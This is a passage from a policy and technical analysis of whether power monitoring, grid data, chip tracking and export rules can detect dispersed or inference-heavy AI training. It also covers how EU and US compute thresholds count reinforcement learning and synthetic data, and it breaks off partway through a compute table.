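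In distillation, the teacher model runs in its owner's data centres, among ordinary customer requests, while the student's developer may run only a short training job. Anthropic could detect the campaigns because it could see the accounts and requests, but a monitor watching the student's data centre would not have seen either.

Defenders of monitoring large runs can reply that someone still had to train the source model. If monitors find every large pretraining run, they know roughly how good a starting model anyone else could have, and limiting those runs would also limit the supply of better source models. This argument is strongest when the owner keeps the source model closed. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public.

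It is weaker for models that are already public, because nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Distillation alone usually leaves the student below its teacher, but a developer can train the student further with reinforcement learning and generate the rollouts at many sites. How far the student could then surpass its teacher depends on the returns to reinforcement learning, on which Ord and Epoch AI disagree.

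## Can a monitor tell reinforcement learning from serving users?

A monitor with a power meter could probably recognise the part of a reinforcement learning run that updates the weights, but probably couldn't tell the part that generates rollouts from ordinary inference. The evidence for both judgements is indirect. Four studies from September to November 2026 tested what power measurements reveal about what AI chips are doing, but none recorded a reinforcement learning run. They show that a detector can reliably recognise ordinary training, often even when the operator disguises it. How well these results apply to reinforcement learning depends on how closely the work on each pool of chips in a run resembles the workloads tested.

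### What training looks like on a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues base their study of facility power on published measurements in which chips compute for 55–80% of each synchronous training step, and power falls by about 30% while they exchange gradients. With roughly one step per second, a graph of power fluctuations by frequency has a sharp peak near one cycle per second.

A probe on a single chip can distinguish the parts of a training step: the prediction (forward pass), the gradient calculation (backward pass) and the weight update. Inference has no backward pass or weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identify the update as the clearest mark of training. It consists mostly of moving data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

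To serve a request, a model reads the prompt in a short burst at high power, then writes the answer over a longer time at lower power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 serving runs. Power during fine-tuning followed a regular rhythm, with deep drops whenever the run paused to save its progress. Power during serving depended most on when requests arrived. When requests were sparse or came in bursts, the chips ran out of work between them, and the range of their power draw widened from about 20 watts to 1,100.

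Serving usually lacks a steady rhythm, but Wang and colleagues found an exception. When a server keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and the answers are about equally long, the requests start and finish together. The power pattern then repeats with each new batch, with a period close to the average time an answer takes. A generator in reinforcement learning also keeps many answers in progress at once, so the exception may apply to it too.

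### Recognising training on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. They fine-tuned each of 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, in three ways and also ran inference on each. They added 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen. The probe took ten million readings a second, but cutting that rate by a factor of 256 made little difference.

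They also recorded 680 traces of training disguised as inference in four different ways. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the hardest only 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the dip during the weight update raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98%. The test is weak evidence about disguises that nobody has tried yet, and a determined operator would have more time to find one than the researchers did.

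Rahman and Tajdari's earlier paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training with Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), used the chips' own sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar measurements. Across nine types of chip, the method reached about 98% accuracy from readings taken once a second, but it detected the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. It needs no added hardware. However, the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could send false ones. An outside probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it on the chip's power supply and guard it.

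At a large facility, judging each trace separately would produce too many false alarms, even with a low error rate. Ten thousand chips produce 173 million five-second traces a day. If 1% of the inference traces looked like training, there would be about 1.7 million false alarms a day. A practical monitor therefore has to combine evidence over time or across chips before it raises an alarm.

### Recognising training from the facility's supply

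A meter on the main supply needs much less equipment, but it measures all the chips together. Training also speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the peak in the spectrum shifts. Kimpson and colleagues handled this with a method from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

Their program divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how far the power at every frequency stands out from the typical level, on a logarithmic scale. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

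score = (sum of contrasts along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) / number of frames

A training run produces a strong peak that moves slowly, so a path can follow it and gain high contrast in every frame. Inference produces scattered peaks, and jumping between them offsets most of the contrast a path gains.

On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms on 1% of windows without a main training run. The detection rate of simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency fell from 98% to 23% when the rhythm varied moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, which is far less demanding than putting a probe on every chip.

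A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would still produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows from longer observation into a single test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. They tried eight ways of disguising training, and only one hid most windows from the program. Its most effective form hid 73% of the five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. The disguise didn't slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. A model with 30 million parameters needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers tuned its settings. It is unknown whether a frontier model would need a similar increase in compute.

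All the power traces in this study are synthetic. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and haven't compared it with real traces. This matters because the false-alarm rate depends on how inference behaves.

The program also responds to regular rhythms that training doesn't cause. In another simulation, three classifiers that combined several measures of the trace labelled five kinds of non-training work as training at least 97% of the time. One of the five kinds was inference with requests arriving in regular bursts. Kimpson and colleagues warn that ordinary batch inference, such as running a model over a large set of test questions, may also have a cycle that resembles training.

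The study covers only training with step cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, and it explicitly excludes runs that don't use synchronous steps. One of the further simulations, labelled "asynchronous training", models a run whose steps have unsteady timing. The classifiers detected it in 47–100% of traces, but this result can't be applied to asynchronous reinforcement learning, because the simulation doesn't model separate pools for generating rollouts and updating weights.

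### Comparing the work with a declaration

A monitor can learn what the permitted work looks like and report anything else, rather than learning what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings of its supply current. The operator declares three activities: reading prompts, writing answers and standing idle. The verifier records examples of each and fits a statistical model to them. The monitor examines the current in five-second windows and raises an alarm if at least three of five consecutive windows look unlike the declared work.

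This check flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although it had never been given an example of training, disguised or not. In the continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, inside declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a typical delay of 3 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 8.35 of those hours. The chip spent less than half an hour generating answers. The monitor raised no false alarms during that time, but so short a test can't rule out a rate of six an hour. A facility with thousands of chips would need a far lower rate.

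The check also depends heavily on its reference recordings. With a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of answer-writing on other days as suspicious, so the verifier has to record on several days. When the reference left out a declared activity, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which revealed the mistake. But when Kimpson used idle time to set the alarm threshold without including it in the statistical model, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm. Contaminated recordings can cause the same silent failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run known training on the chip to confirm that the monitor reacts.

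An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, since the monitor reacted just as strongly to work unrelated to AI. This may not be a drawback if the agreement requires operators to declare everything, because any undeclared work is then worth investigating. But a company that serves many models to many customers would have a great deal to declare. The test covered one model with 168 million parameters, so it can't show how well the method would work for such a company.

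Kimpson also ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings. The version that learned from examples of disguised training labelled every window of prompt-reading as training. The version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4% of those windows, but missed one hidden run completely. A detector can therefore do well on its developers' data and still misjudge a normal part of serving users in recordings made elsewhere.

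### How much computation a meter can rule out

A verifier may also want to know how much computation took place in total. Every operation uses energy, so electricity use seems to set an upper limit. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how tight this limit is if the operator tries to hide work.

The difficulty is that the energy per operation isn't fixed. On the A100 chip they measured, it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly depending on the number format. Even when the verifier knows the format, the data and other conditions still change it by a factor of two. The verifier must accept any total that honest work could have produced, and this leaves room for hidden work:

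hidden operations ≤ (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) / lowest energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, the declared work occupies 42% of the chip's capacity of 312 trillion operations per second. An uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation then leaves 143 watts unexplained, and uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else adds 41 watts, for a total of 184. If a hidden operation takes 0.51 picojoules, 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them per second, or 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. The ratio can exceed 1 because some kinds of arithmetic run faster than the declared kind.

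This is an upper bound, and no one has shown that an operator could reach it. In a practical demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity. So power alone only weakly constrains the total.

The bound falls from 1.16 to 0.34 if the verifier can rerun the declared work and also knows the chip's clock speed. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must resemble one of two measured language-model computations, and to 0.059 if the verifier can also rule out an unusually low overhead. But nobody yet has a deployable way to verify the clock speed independently. Without that check, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The figures also come from one type of chip, and there is no equivalent yet for a whole facility.

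The bound is probably even weaker for inference-heavy work. In the Olmo 3 run, the generator chips drew about 600 watts while using 0.5% of their peak arithmetic speed, or roughly 120 picojoules per operation. Dense arithmetic on the A100 used 1 to 2 picojoules per operation. The chips differ, but most of the gap comes from the time and energy needed for memory access when generating text. Wang and colleagues found that the energy needed to generate one token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 when a server handled 256 requests at once instead of one. The same meter reading from an inference server could therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations, unless the verifier also knows how the server handled its requests.

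### Where reinforcement learning would fit

The recordings behind these detectors cover fine-tuning, inference, idle time and work unrelated to AI, but not reinforcement learning. LLM-PowerTrace doesn't include it either. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) reports power measurements of reinforcement learning on up to 80 H100s, with models of 12 to 49 billion parameters, but its purpose was to save electricity and it didn't test any detector. Any claim about how a monitor would classify a reinforcement learning run is therefore inferred from measurements of the run's parts.

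Sharma and colleagues measured generation, weight updates, the transfer of new weights, and a fourth phase in which software calculates the probability the model assigns to each token of the finished answers. That last phase is a forward pass over existing text, physically much like reading a prompt. If one pool of chips does everything, each chip goes through all four phases in turn, while separate pools each have their own pattern.

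| Chips | Likely power pattern | Closest tested workload | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Regular computing and exchanging, then waiting | Fine-tuning | Recognisable on the chip, less certain at the facility's meter |
| Mixed pool | Long stretches of inference with shorter stretches of training | Training hidden inside inference | Recognisable on the chip |
| Generator, waiting for each update | High power that falls as answers finish, then a pause | None | A slow rhythm, which no one has tested |
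| Generator, running continuously | Steady high power with brief interruptions | Inference under constant load | Hard to distinguish from other bulk inference |

**The trainer.** A trainer performs forward passes, backward passes and weight updates, as in fine-tuning, so a probe on one of its chips should recognise it. However, the 97% accuracy may not hold, because every training trace that Gargiulo and Kulp used contained at least one complete weight update. A reinforcement learning trainer may process thousands of long rollouts before each update, and in the runs described earlier the time between updates ranged from 45 seconds to 25 minutes. At 25 minutes, a random five-second trace has about a 0.3% chance of including the update. The backward pass would still be there, and a monitor that watches continuously would eventually record the update too.

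The same delay affects a meter on the facility's supply. Kimpson and colleagues searched for cycles of a few seconds at most, so they would not have found one lasting several minutes. Each long cycle may still contain a faster rhythm. The trainer usually processes a batch in many small portions, and when the model is spread over many chips, the chips exchange data while working on each portion. It is unclear whether this produces a clear peak. The verifier could also look for slower cycles, since a run with 25-minute updates repeats its pattern 58 times a day. But the length of answers varies during training, so those cycles would be less regular than the steps of pretraining.

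A trainer may also be hard to find among the generators. It used only 12% of the electricity for reinforcement learning in the final run for the larger Olmo model. The facility simulations mostly gave the main training run 90% of the AI load. The program also found every run with a smaller share, some as low as 20%, but other training jobs made up the rest of the load, so this was an easy test and a poor guide to finding a small trainer surrounded by inference. In a separate simulation, classifiers recognised a run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work.

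Scale may help the verifier, because the fluctuations of independent inference servers partly cancel out. If 100 similar servers fluctuate independently, their total fluctuation is only about 10 times that of one server, while 100 synchronised trainer chips produce a swing 100 times as large as one chip's. The simulation treated all inference as a single fluctuating server, so its inference load was probably noisier than that of a large real facility. A synchronised trainer could therefore remain visible even with a small share of the power, but this needs testing on real hardware.

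In a mixed pool, where the same chips generate and train, checking a claim that the chips only run inference should work quite well. In the maths run measured by He and colleagues, rollouts took 91% of the time. At that ratio, a ten-minute cycle would leave 54 seconds for everything else, including training. Kimpson's monitor caught much shorter episodes of training inside inference, though only with one tiny model on one chip. But even a considerably less sensitive monitor would get a new chance to detect training every ten minutes.

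The same run would be harder to identify with a facility meter. The program's score is an average over five minutes, so 54 seconds of regular steps would make up less than a fifth of the window. Shorter windows would reduce this dilution but make each measurement noisier. No one has reported how the program performs on a run that alternates like this.

**Generators that wait.** In a synchronous run with separate pools, the generators start a batch together and then wait for the trainer. Wang and colleagues found that a chip draws more power as it writes more answers at once, but that its power levels off when there are many. The generators' power should therefore stay high at first, then fall as only the longest answers remain. A meter on either pool alone would show this pattern clearly, but it would be partly hidden from a meter covering both, because the trainer becomes busy as the generators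 become idle.

Energy-saving measures could make this contrast stronger. Sharma and colleagues found that a waiting pool normally continues to draw considerable power, and their controller lowers its clock speed until the next phase begins. In one run with separate pools, fixed lower speeds reduced energy per token by 28% while slowing training by only 0.4%, so average power fell by more than a quarter. A verifier that had recorded the declared work at normal clock speeds might then receive false alarms. The detectors do not use the overall level of power, which offers some protection, but a change in clock speed can also change the timing.

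**Generators that run continuously.** An asynchronous generator gives a monitor the least evidence. Its answers differ so much in length that its requests wouldn't all finish and be replaced together, as happened in the experiments with a fixed number of equally long answers, so its chips should draw steady, high power. In all four of Sharma and colleagues' asynchronous tests of the controller, it slowed only the trainer, so even a company trying to save energy might run its generators at normal speed, like any busy inference server.

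Unlike this steady load, a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' activity. But companies also run models steadily to process documents, evaluate new versions or write synthetic data, so a rule that treated steady inference as evidence of reinforcement learning would produce many false alarms. It would also miss reinforcement learning whose generation fills a chatbot's quiet hours, because that generation would not look steady.

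The pauses to load new weights are a more promising clue. Power should dip during each pause. Sharma and colleagues' generators then reprocess the text so far to rebuild the cache for every unfinished answer, so power should rise sharply on many servers at about the same time. Ordinary services also load new models, but rarely every few minutes. A monitor could look for this pattern in existing power readings, and the next study could test this. The pattern would only be circumstantial evidence, since the readings don't show whether the new weights came from a trainer.

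Checking a site's activity against its operator's declaration is also weakest here. If the operator has declared that the site runs a certain model for users, generating rollouts with that model is nearly the same physical activity as the declared work. Kimpson's monitor would have no basis for an alarm, except perhaps during the interruptions. A rollout differs from a customer's answer in how the text is used afterwards, and that may happen at another site, after the chip has moved on to other work.

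## What stays visible when the work is spread out?

Spreading inference-heavy training over many sites leaves no single large building for a monitor to spot, but the developer still needs the chips, the electricity and the money. It may need more of all three, because chips generate text inefficiently. Whether this helps a monitor depends mostly on how many chips the developer, or its country, already uses for other things.

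### The same programme at one site and at ten

Take a programme of 10^26 FLOP that has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The number of chips it needs is

chips = operations / (top speed × share of top speed reached × seconds)

These figures assume H100s with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the power for servers and cooling. Estimates of this draw range from about 1 kilowatt to 1.6 kilowatts, which Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. If the chips run at 40% of top speed, as in good pretraining, the programme needs 29,000 chips and 40 megawatts. At 10%, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, it needs 116,000 chips and 160 megawatts.

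The last column of the table replaces the H100s with B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. One B200 does about as much arithmetic as 2.25 H100s, and Parshall's figures imply that it needs roughly 60% as much power as H100s for the same work.

| Programme | Share of top speed | H100s | Total power | Each of ten sites | Each site with B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 40% | 29,000 | 40 MW | 4 MW | 2.5 MW |
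| 10^26 FLOP | 10% | 116,000 | 160 MW | 16 MW | 10 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.4 MW | 0.25 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 11,600 | 16 MW | 1.6 MW | 1 MW |

For the larger programme, the drop from 40% to 10% raises electricity use from about 97 to 390 gigawatt-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it raises the rental bill from $140 million to $560 million. The power figures for 10% are probably a little high, because a chip draws somewhat less power when generating text than in pretraining.

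Ten sites may not be enough to hide the slower version. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A building with 10,000 H100s needs a cooling plant that looks far too large for it, whereas 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital, and 100 fit into a shipping container. The 4-megawatt sites would therefore probably go unnoticed, but the 16-megawatt sites would not. The developer would need at least 17 sites to bring each below 10 megawatts, assuming nothing else runs there.

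A real programme would mix fast and slow work. Suppose it consists entirely of reinforcement learning and the trainer uses a quarter of the rollouts, so that generation makes up 57% of the operations. With generators at 10% of top speed and the trainer at 40%, the programme needs 66,000 generator chips and 12,400 trainer chips. The generators can go almost anywhere. The trainer is hard to split, and at 17 megawatts it would be large enough for a satellite to find. To get it below 10 megawatts, the developer would have to train on only about a tenth of the rollouts, and would then need 89,000 generator chips. At 10^25 FLOP the trainer draws less than 2 megawatts, which is too little for a satellite to find it.

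Training over a longer period is also harder to detect because it needs fewer chips. Parshall allows two years instead of 100 days and assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's speed. At 40% of top speed, 10^26 FLOP then takes only about 2,000 chips. But two years is a reasonable limit only if an international agreement has slowed AI progress. Parshall calculates that at the current pace, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it.

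### What the power grid can reveal

Parshall studied whether utilities could find undeclared chips. The study starts with a group of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave unregistered. Such a group has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to generate rollouts with a trillion-parameter model. It draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American homes use.

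Such a load is hard to hide if it has its own meter. Only 16% of commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of them use much less at night than by day. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging over 50 kilowatts, only six had a load nearly as flat as that of AI chips. Utilities already find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and passed their names to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that they had 4,000 sites, each using 20–40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

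A careful operator would put the chips behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the chips, which leaves about 235,000 possible hosts for a group of 16 chips, fewer than a thousand for a group of 2,048, and around fifty for a single site of 20,000. Power meters can't detect these chips directly, so inspectors would have to visit hosts at random. A 10^26 FLOP programme over two years needs at least 124 groups of 16. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one group with about 2,800 visits a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. For a 10^25 FLOP programme, with only 13 groups to find, the same chance would take 24,000 visits a year.

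These numbers hold only if an inspector always recognises hidden chips and small groups don't hide behind the very largest hosts. If small groups do hide there, the number of visits rises from 2,800 to about 7,400. But Parshall modelled pretraining, and slow generation would make the inspectors' task easier. If generation ran at 10% of top speed, the same programme would need about 500 groups, and 700 visits a year would be enough. Every additional host also adds people who might talk, such as electricians and server repair technicians.

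Even a 95% chance of being caught may not deter everyone. In Parshall's model, a rational developer cheats if

chance of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If the developer values a frontier model at twenty times the penalty, it will cheat even at 95%.

The method works best for a government searching its own territory, since a rival state would control its own grid data. It also relies on trustworthy meters and leaves out power that a site generates for itself. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a 2026 study of chips hidden at sea, concludes that an ordinary industrial building is a much easier hiding place because nobody would wonder about the deliveries or the staff.

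Existing energy rules cover some declared sites. The European Union has required data centres to report their energy use since September 2024, according to HWG's *Energy Advisory* (2024). Nixon Peabody's *Data center siting strategies* (2026) describes US plans for uniform rules on connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more to the grid. Each of the ten 16-megawatt sites would be just below that threshold. Neither set of rules requires operators to report what their chips are doing.

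### Chips, contracts and cables

Chip purchases are the most durable sign because dispersal doesn't reduce the number of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that tracking works about as well for small sites as for large ones, since the inspector follows each chip from the factory. Tracking is weaker for chips already in use. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. The slow 10^26 FLOP programme needs only about a ninth of that number, although the missing chips probably have many different owners.

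Renting chips also leaves records, because a cloud company knows who pays for its chips and how heavily each customer uses them. Some governments have begun to ask for this information. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes US conditions for exporting H200s to China, under which the exporter must explain how the buyer screens its customers and list the intended remote users in certain countries. A developer that rents from ten companies leaves ten sets of records, but somebody has to combine them to see the developer's total use.

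Network links reveal much less. MIRI's draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that this is slower than the connections AI hardware uses but faster than almost any home connection. Ordinary pretraining needs far more bandwidth than this, but weight updates for a trillion-parameter model average only about 0.1 gigabits per second, 1/250 of the limit. A regular stream of updates from one place to many might still be recognisable, though a developer can send the updates through ordinary cloud storage.

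The trainer's cluster is the part most worth looking for, because its chips must be close together and monitors could probably recognise its work with a meter. But the cluster may be small. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers a developer that generates rollouts on its declared chips and hides only the trainer, which uses 5% of its computing capacity. That share is smaller than the 15% median error in past intelligence estimates of hidden weapons.

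Watching only the largest sites no longer works well. The sites in Epoch AI's catalogue of frontier data centres hold 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, so rollouts could come from any of the other 85%. A single check can also miss work that comes in bursts. If a data centre generates rollouts for eight hours each night, a check at a random time misses them two times out of three, and it takes eight such checks to have at least a 95% chance of catching the work in progress. The inspector would still have to distinguish the rollouts from serving users. A single check is still good evidence of how many chips a site has, because the chips are there whether or not they are in use.

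### Was decentralised training a policy problem?

The news site Transformer's 2025 article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* relied largely on two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who pointed out that only about a dozen companies owned enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who rented a lot of capacity. A secret network would cost millions or billions of dollars, its sites would still be large, and connecting them would require fibre-optic construction that anyone could see. The article made an exception for reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and might not require the large sites or the new cables.

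The argument about ownership has held up fairly well, as Epoch AI's success in tracing chips shows. The argument about cost holds only for the largest runs. Rahman estimated in May 2026 what it would cost to pretrain a model on groups of at most 16 H100s, or chips of equal speed, with the groups connected by home internet links. The hardware would cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP and $31 million for 10^25 FLOP, which many companies could afford. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need $3.8 billion of hardware at 4,706 sites, and the model would be only about as good as one trained in a single cluster with 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

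Even that last barrier is uncertain. Parshall revised Rahman's simulator, assumed links ten times as fast, and found that 298 sites of the same size could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years. Their site counts differ by a factor of 16, and nobody has tested either estimate with a run that large. Both studies contradict the claim about fibre-optic construction, at least for smaller models. When Transformer published its article, developers had used the new low-communication methods to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Rahman has since used results from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model whose developers compressed the exchanges between sites 146-fold with little loss of quality.

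Later evidence also supports the exception for reinforcement learning. Cursor has since generated rollouts on two continents, and in smaller experiments distance reduced output by only a few per cent. Dispersed pretraining loses far more at scale. Rahman's 10^26 FLOP example wastes about 92% of its arithmetic compared with an ideal run in one cluster.

But some of Transformer's reasons for calm still hold for reinforcement learning. Cursor rented its generators in several regions through a specialist company, which left contracts and bills. A government could still have found out who had access to that many chips. It would have had much more trouble learning what the chips were for, a problem the 2025 argument didn't resolve.

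### Few chips or many

Suppose a country has 50,000 H100s and inspectors have counted them all. If it used every chip only for a 10^26 FLOP programme, it could finish in 58 days at 40% of top speed, or 231 days at 10%. The total number of chips limits how much of this work the country can do, however many buildings it divides them among, and inefficient generation tightens that limit. The inspectors can therefore know that the country can't do much of this work without identifying what each building is running.

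Google had chips equivalent to about 3 million H100s in late 2025, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*. The slow programme would occupy less than 4% of them and the fast one about 1%. To rule out either from the total alone, a verifier would have to account for more than 96% or 99%, respectively, of the chips' available time. Scher and Thiergart propose this kind of accounting, in which an operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This standard is demanding for a company whose customers' use rises and falls every day. The fleet also gives the developer a lawful explanation for its purchases, electricity use and many sites, so the signs that would expose a secret network would not attract attention.

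China falls between these cases. Epoch AI's count attributes 1.12 million advanced AI chips to it. If these are about as fast as H100s, they could run nine slow 10^26 FLOP programmes at once, provided they do nothing else. A complete register would put an upper bound on how many such programmes China could run but couldn't rule out one or two. A count by owner also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

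### The US rule on rented chips

For years, US law largely did not restrict such rentals. In 2009 the Commerce Department advised that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November 2026.

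Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

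The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese developer would have to spread the slow 10^26 FLOP programme over about 150 data centres to run it without a licence. A 10^25 FLOP programme would need about 15.

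The rule accounts for some dispersal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One company's network of sites could easily qualify. It is less clear whether the definition covers generators at unrelated companies that only download new weights from cloud storage. The law firm lists how to add up sites as a main issue for public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

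The rule has an advantage for inference-heavy training because it counts capacity regardless of how it is used. Its text refers to both training and running advanced models, so a customer gains nothing by disguising rollouts as service to users. Enforcement relies on suppliers and data centres to check their customers' identity and ownership, and a front company could mislead them. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, and that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

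The rule doesn't cover chips inside China or American companies' use of their own chips. The bureau can also approve rentals case by case, and a licensed customer may then use the chips for rollouts as well as for running a chatbot, unless the licence restricts this.

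## Do compute thresholds count this work?

Compute thresholds count part of this work. European Union law counts most of the inference that goes into training a model, and California's law names reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. Neither counts the computation a finished model uses to answer users. Under both laws, if one company publishes a base model and another builds on it, their combined compute can pass a threshold without anyone clearly having to report it.

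### The European Union's count

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that match the most advanced ones, and presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that total or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

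The Act counts cumulative compute. Under its preamble, this covers all compute meant to improve the model before deployment, including pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain how to add it up. If a model generates 100 examples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data is public. If the developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

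Developers may leave out the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation or a reward model that scores rollouts. They may also leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research that only added to their staff's knowledge.

The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but the rule for private synthetic data fits them well, since a rollout is unpublished text that a model writes and a developer trains on. Under that rule, discarded rollouts would count too. Running a reward model probably also counts, because the exemption covers only training one.

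A developer's estimate of training compute must be accurate to within 30%, which is harder for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. One permitted method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of top speed they reached. Developers can easily overestimate that share for chips doing generation, and a software meter such as veRL's can omit generation entirely.

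### The American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The statute has no rule on whether compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total.

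Developers of frontier models must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't require anyone to report a compute total, so the state relies on developers to recognise that the law applies to them.

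New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10^26 figure. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with a law of this kind.

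The rules may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

The first American threshold was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI interprets this total as including pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. The order also required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. A developer that spread 116,000 H100s evenly over ten sites would have had no cluster to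 report.

### A model that two companies build

Suppose company A pretrains a model and publishes the weights. Company B has a model of the same size write training data, keeps a tenth of it and trains A's model on that. B then runs reinforcement learning and trains on a quarter of the rollouts. With the ratios between generation and training worked out earlier, the compute could be:

| Work | Company | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
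|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the base model | A | 6.0 |
| Writing synthetic data | B | 3.0 |
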